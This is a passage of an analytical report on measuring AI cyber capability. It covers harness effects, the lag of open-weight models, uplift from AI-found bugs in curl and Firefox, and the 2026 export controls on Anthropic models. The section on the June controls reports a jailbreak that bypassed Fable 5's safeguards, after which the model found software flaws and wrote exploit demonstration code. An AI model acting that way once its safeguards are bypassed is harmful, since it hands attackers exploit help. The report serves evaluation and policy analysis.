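If the gap between the two series doubles every year because newer models make better use of large budgets, the best system's task length doubles every 3.4 months. If the gap halves every year because newer models need less help, the task length doubles every 7.7 months. AISI's estimate is compatible with either, so it can't be used to forecast the best system's task length unless the gap is also measured.

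AISI can't easily measure that gap with its present tasks. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the 4.7-month trend, but AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend, and six long tasks are too few to tell.

### The lag of open-weight models

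In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. In the July estimate, GLM-5.2 lagged by 4 months on short tasks and DeepSeek V4-Pro by 5. The top of the range, nearly 7 months, comes from GLM-5.2's results on the simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

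The token budget doesn't seem to explain the result on short tasks. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model as before. The kind of task matters more. Using outside data, AISI had earlier found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 months on a general index of model ability and by up to 8 months on METR's time horizons. Open models may struggle more with long tasks, or their developers may have concentrated on the best-known benchmarks.

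AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. This makes the lag between open and closed models look too long only if closed models would gain less from the same effort. If a new public harness doubled the length of tasks that both could complete, the lag would stay the same, but if it did so only for open models, the lag would shrink by one doubling time.

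For defenders, the lag is a period of warning before anyone can download today's leading capabilities. This calls for a different comparison, because the closed system's present ability is a fixed target, while an open model will try to reach it with whatever harness exists by then. A better public harness therefore shortens the warning even if it helps closed models equally:

months of warning = lag in a fixed harness − doubling time × log₂(harness gain)

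Suppose the lag is 6 months and the length of tasks open models can complete also doubles every 4.7 months. A public harness that let those models complete tasks 50% longer would reduce the warning time from 6 months to about 3.3, and one that doubled the length would reduce it to 1.3.

Nobody has measured the gain from a better harness on AISI's tasks, and results elsewhere vary widely. GLM-5.2 scored 32 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 on SWE-Test with feedback, but about a point lower on Harbor-Index. AISI also can't tell whether open models stall on the simulated networks because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. A harness with better memory might help them keep track of the plan without making up for a missing skill.

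### What a forecast should publish

Some forecasts can't be checked. R&D World quotes Lee Klarich, chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who estimated in May 2026 that organisations had "a narrow three-to-five-month window" before AI-driven exploits became the new norm. The quoted forecast doesn't specify a harness, budget or success rate, or define the new norm, so two people could look at the same attacks and disagree about whether he was right, even though the window had closed by late October.

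A forecast of cyber capability should publish two series, with the details needed to repeat each one.

| | Fixed-harness series | Best-system series |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One published version, unchanged throughout | The best one found by each date, with its version |
| Budget | The same tokens and attempts for every model | Tokens, attempts and dollars for each result, plus the cost of improving the harness |
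| Reliability | One stated success rate | The same success rate |
| Model | Exact checkpoint and test date | Exact checkpoint and test date, including any further training |

Whenever a better harness appears, testers should run at least one older model in it as well as the newest one, giving the older model the same budget it had in the previous harness. If the older model's task length doubles, the harness caused the doubling, and the forecaster can decide whether to expect another.

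## Judging uplift from published discoveries

The same AI system can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another, depending on what each could do before. Uplift is what a given actor can do with a new system beyond what the same actor could do without it. If R is the number of confirmed findings the actor makes in a fixed time, then

uplift = R(actor, public tools and the new system) − R(actor, public tools only)

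Suppose a security team finds six flaws in a week with tools anyone can get, and nine when it also has the new system. The uplift is three flaws, although a press release would probably list all nine as the system's finds.

Uplift also differs from the result of a model swap, which keeps the harness fixed. An actor without the new system can use any public model in any public harness, so a new model may do far better than an old one in a particular harness and still give little uplift if the actor could already find the same flaws another way.

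A published discovery provides at best the first term of the formula, the result with the new system. Companies seldom publish the searches that found nothing, and they choose the targets. A flaw's age is weak evidence that it was hard to find, because a flaw can go unnoticed for 20 years if nobody examines the code closely. Experts usually run the search and check the results, so the discovery is also little help in judging what a beginner could do. Measuring the second term requires the same people to search the same code without the new system, which hardly anyone does.

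### Five reports on curl

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes how curl came to be scanned. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted, but the access didn't arrive. Someone who already had access eventually scanned curl for him, and he received the report on 6 May 2026.

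The report describes the search as "hand-driven". Subagents read files in parallel, and a main session checked each suspected flaw against the source code. The search also covered variants of curl's past vulnerabilities, but used no conventional code scanner. Stenberg doesn't identify the person who ran the search or give its cost.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three others were shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug.

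In the eight to ten months before the Mythos analysis, other AI tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the same code, probably including a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg saw no evidence that the Mythos setup found more problems, or more advanced ones, than these tools had, but he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

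That head start can reverse a comparison. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an older tool has a 60% chance of finding each one, and a new model has an 80% chance, independently of the older tool.

| Invented data: flaws found out of 100 | Older tool | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Older tool searches first | 60 | 32 |
| New model searches first | 12 | 80 |

If the older tool is run first, it finds nearly twice as many flaws as the better model. For maintainers who have already used the older tool, the uplift is at most 32 flaws, and less if rerunning the older tool would have found some of them.

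But curl still had other flaws. According to the *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) on daniel.haxx.se, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, presumably including the one Mythos found. Stenberg later wrote there that the project had confirmed 81 so far in 2026. Some may have been in new code, but the May scan very probably missed many that were already there.

Anthropic's later scanning service, OSS Scanner, found a high-severity memory error in curl, whereas the May scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the error was present in May, the scan missed it because of a limitation in the model, the harness or the budget. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said which model the service uses, so we can't tell whether the later success came from a better model or a better harness.

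In November, OSS Scanner reported another 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. He thought somebody else would probably have found these flaws if curl hadn't asked for the scan, because many people now have capable models and harnesses. If so, the uplift was small. Running one of the earlier AI tools on the version Anthropic scanned would test this.

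### The 271 Firefox bugs

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier scan of nearly 6,000 C++ files with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Firefox 150 total is about twelve times the Firefox 148 total, but the model wasn't the only thing that had changed.

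*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla's engineers built their own harness after fixing the first set of bugs Anthropic reported. They based it on their existing fuzzing systems and tuned it while watching Opus 4.6 search for ways out of the browser's sandbox. They then ran many copies at once, each assigned to one file. The harness was ready by the time Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

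Mozilla's breakdown of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April 2026 allows a closer comparison. Mozilla says the remaining 111 divide roughly into thirds, so three of these figures are approximate.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview in the same pipeline, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
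| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about eight times as many of April's fixes as the other models in the pipeline. Mozilla doesn't say how long each model ran or which files it searched, so this isn't a fair model swap either. A better test would run Opus 4.6 in the finished pipeline on the code from before the fixes, with the same files and budget Mythos Preview had.

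People did much of the work around the model. They helped choose which files and functions to search, removed duplicates, judged severity, and wrote and tested the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

Even so, the Firefox case is good evidence that the model and harness together gave Mozilla substantial uplift. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. Its engineers worked unusually long days in this period, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise to 423. The uplift seems to have been in speed and coverage, since Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it saw.

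The 271 bugs are much weaker evidence of what an attacker would gain. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, but it bases that rating on signs such as the type of crash and generally doesn't build exploits. Taking over a user's computer usually requires several flaws. For the sandbox escapes, Mozilla's harness assumed that the attacker already controlled the process that displays web pages.

Mozilla also published some evidence of failure, which is rare. The harness's logs showed many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used. All of them failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close that route.

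### The June export controls

In June 2026, a dispute over uplift led Anthropic to shut down two models. On 9 June, it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

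Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. With its safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

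Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

Comparing Fable 5 with public models was the right approach, but Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of attempts or the number of false reports. Testers who already know the answer can make the task easier by telling a model where to look, as experiments by AISLE and Semgrep showed. Anthropic described the flaws as previously known, so some models may have seen them in training. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result.

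The tests, even if fair, covered only the flaws described in Amazon's report. The same jailbreak might have helped Fable 5 find harder flaws that public models miss. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe a test on harder flaws. So the two sides could have disagreed about the danger even if they agreed on everything in Amazon's report.

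The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but this doesn't show that it accepted Anthropic's argument. Officials may have decided that the uplift was small, or that the safeguards were now good enough. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

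### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of target or task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can learn it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

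If the first score, capability gain, is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use. Riegler and colleagues report that a finding scores zero if a public tool can match it under three conditions, which make the scale a rule for assigning credit.

| Condition for a zero score | What it holds roughly constant | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The harness is equivalent | Harness | Must it be the same harness, or one that suits the public model equally well? |
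| The timescale is reasonable | Budget and attempts | Does this mean hours or weeks? |
| No extra expert input | Human help | Does a location hint count? |

If a public model fails under these conditions and the new model succeeds, most of the difference should come from the new model.

The timescale can determine the score. Suppose the new model finds a flaw in half its runs and a public model finds it in 1%. The public model needs 69 runs for the same 50% chance. If each run takes an hour, the 69 runs take nearly three days in sequence or one hour in parallel. The parallel runs would cost as much, and someone would have to check 69 sets of reports. The draft partly addresses this by rating a jailbreak's capability gain lower if it produces many wrong answers that an expert has to sort out.

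Under the harness condition, a new model can get credit for a discovery without giving attackers uplift. Suppose the new model finds a flaw using a plain harness, while a public model finds it only with an elaborate one that anyone can download and run. The score might be above zero because the two harnesses aren't equivalent, but an attacker could already have found the flaw with the public model and the elaborate harness. To measure uplift, an assessor should compare the new model with the best combination of publicly available model and harness that the attacker could operate.

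The score for the same ability can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java library. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. This is difficult because the classifier has to allow or block a request before anyone knows which flaw the model would find, and the right decision can change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

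Under this scale, the Amazon findings would score zero if Anthropic's tests met the three conditions. But Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute in which such a rule would have supported its case, and it also ran the tests. An outside assessor would need to repeat the tests to make the score credible.

### Whether to restrict the model

The case for restricting a model can be set out in four premises:

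1. The model gives some attackers abilities that they can't get from public models and harnesses.
2. The restriction keeps those attackers from using it.
3. Defenders use the delay to fix flaws that the attackers would otherwise exploit.
4. This benefit outweighs the harm to defenders who lose access too.

The first premise is well supported for Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but less so for its ability to find flaws. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's report on Fable 5 provides little support for the premise.

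The June directive fits the second premise poorly. It targeted foreign nationals, so a hostile American would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Mythos 5 was already available only to trusted partners for defensive work, so switching it off mainly deprived defenders of it.

Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Extra time helps only if somebody is free to write the fixes. Mozilla used its early access to fix hundreds of bugs, but by early November Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed. By May, the curl maintainers were receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

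The fourth premise depends on how closely attack and defence overlap. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the ability at issue in June was ordinary defensive work, and that removing it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Losing the ability to find and repair flaws would seriously hurt defenders, but attack and defence overlap less in building exploits, which many defenders can do without.

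Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient. Their case runs as follows:

1. Capability depends on the harness as well as the model, so a developer's score is only a lower bound.
2. Restricting one model therefore doesn't limit what attackers can achieve with other models in better harnesses.
3. The person who assembles a harness controls what it adds and can foresee it.
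4. That person should therefore have a duty to assess the whole system.

The second premise follows from the first, but it doesn't show how much a restriction achieves, which depends on the interaction between model and harness. In the invented tables A and B, suppose the weak model is public, the strong one is restricted, and attackers can use either harness once its builders publish it.

| Invented data: bugs attackers find | With the public model | With the restricted model | Bugs the restriction prevents |
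|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, plain harness | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Table A, full harness | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Table B, plain harness | 2 | 28 | 26 |
| Table B, full harness | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Publishing the full harness helps attackers in both tables. In table A it makes restricting the strong model more valuable, because that model makes better use of the harness, while in table B it removes most of the restriction's value. Evidence that harnesses matter therefore doesn't by itself show that restricting a model is pointless.

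The last two premises are about law. Riegler and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act has no clear role for someone who builds a harness around another company's model. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses none. One could reply that anyone who puts an AI system into service already counts as a provider, but Riegler and colleagues answer that a company may use a harness only for internal tests and never put it on the market.

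Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore such a duty, and say it is meant for evaluators, companies that build systems, and buyers who rely on the results. The duty could make the measurements behind a restriction more accurate, but it wouldn't replace the restriction.

Supporters of restriction can also point out that good harnesses take expertise to build, so a typical attacker without a leading model may also lack the skill to compensate. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy is mainly concerned with states and organised criminals, who have the skill, and that others can use a harness once someone publishes it. This reply is convincing for well-funded groups but weaker for everyone else, because someone who downloads a harness still needs test machines and the judgement to recognise a false report.

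Riegler and colleagues also accept that restrictions gain time, but think they gain little. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published results for another developer's model. That model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. These results suggest that Anthropic's lead on such tasks was short. They don't show that the second model could build browser exploits as well, and it may have had safeguards of its own.

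The quick end of the June controls is weaker evidence that restrictions delay attackers only briefly. The government chose to lift the controls after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, so their length doesn't show how long they could have delayed an attacker.

### Novices, skilled teams and defenders

The same system can give very different uplift to different people. A novice who finds nothing with public tools may find a first flaw with a new system, while a skilled team may find the same flaws as before in half the time. The severity scale gives more weight to jailbreaks that help experts, although a government worried about many new attackers might care more about novices.

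No published controlled trial seems to measure how much a new AI system helps people find unknown vulnerabilities. Among the studies discussed so far, RAND's results on novices and hacking puzzles come closest, but a puzzle has a known answer, and solving it doesn't require sorting real flaws from false reports. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study can show how some attackers used Claude, but it has no comparison group and leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch.

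A trial could randomly assign novices to two groups, give both the same code, time and public tools, and give only one the new system. Suppose people without the system confirm two flaws each on average, and people with it confirm three. If the counts vary only by chance, the trial would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Differences in skill would raise that number.

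Skilled teams are scarcer, so each could search two programs, one with the new system and one without, with a coin toss deciding which program gets the new system. If the new system is a restricted model in a public harness, the teams could search the other program with a public model in the same harness. That would separate the value of the model from the value of the harness for people who know how to use both.

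For maintainers, a trial should count completed fixes as well as confirmed flaws. When Stenberg wrote about Anthropic's November report on curl, eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed.
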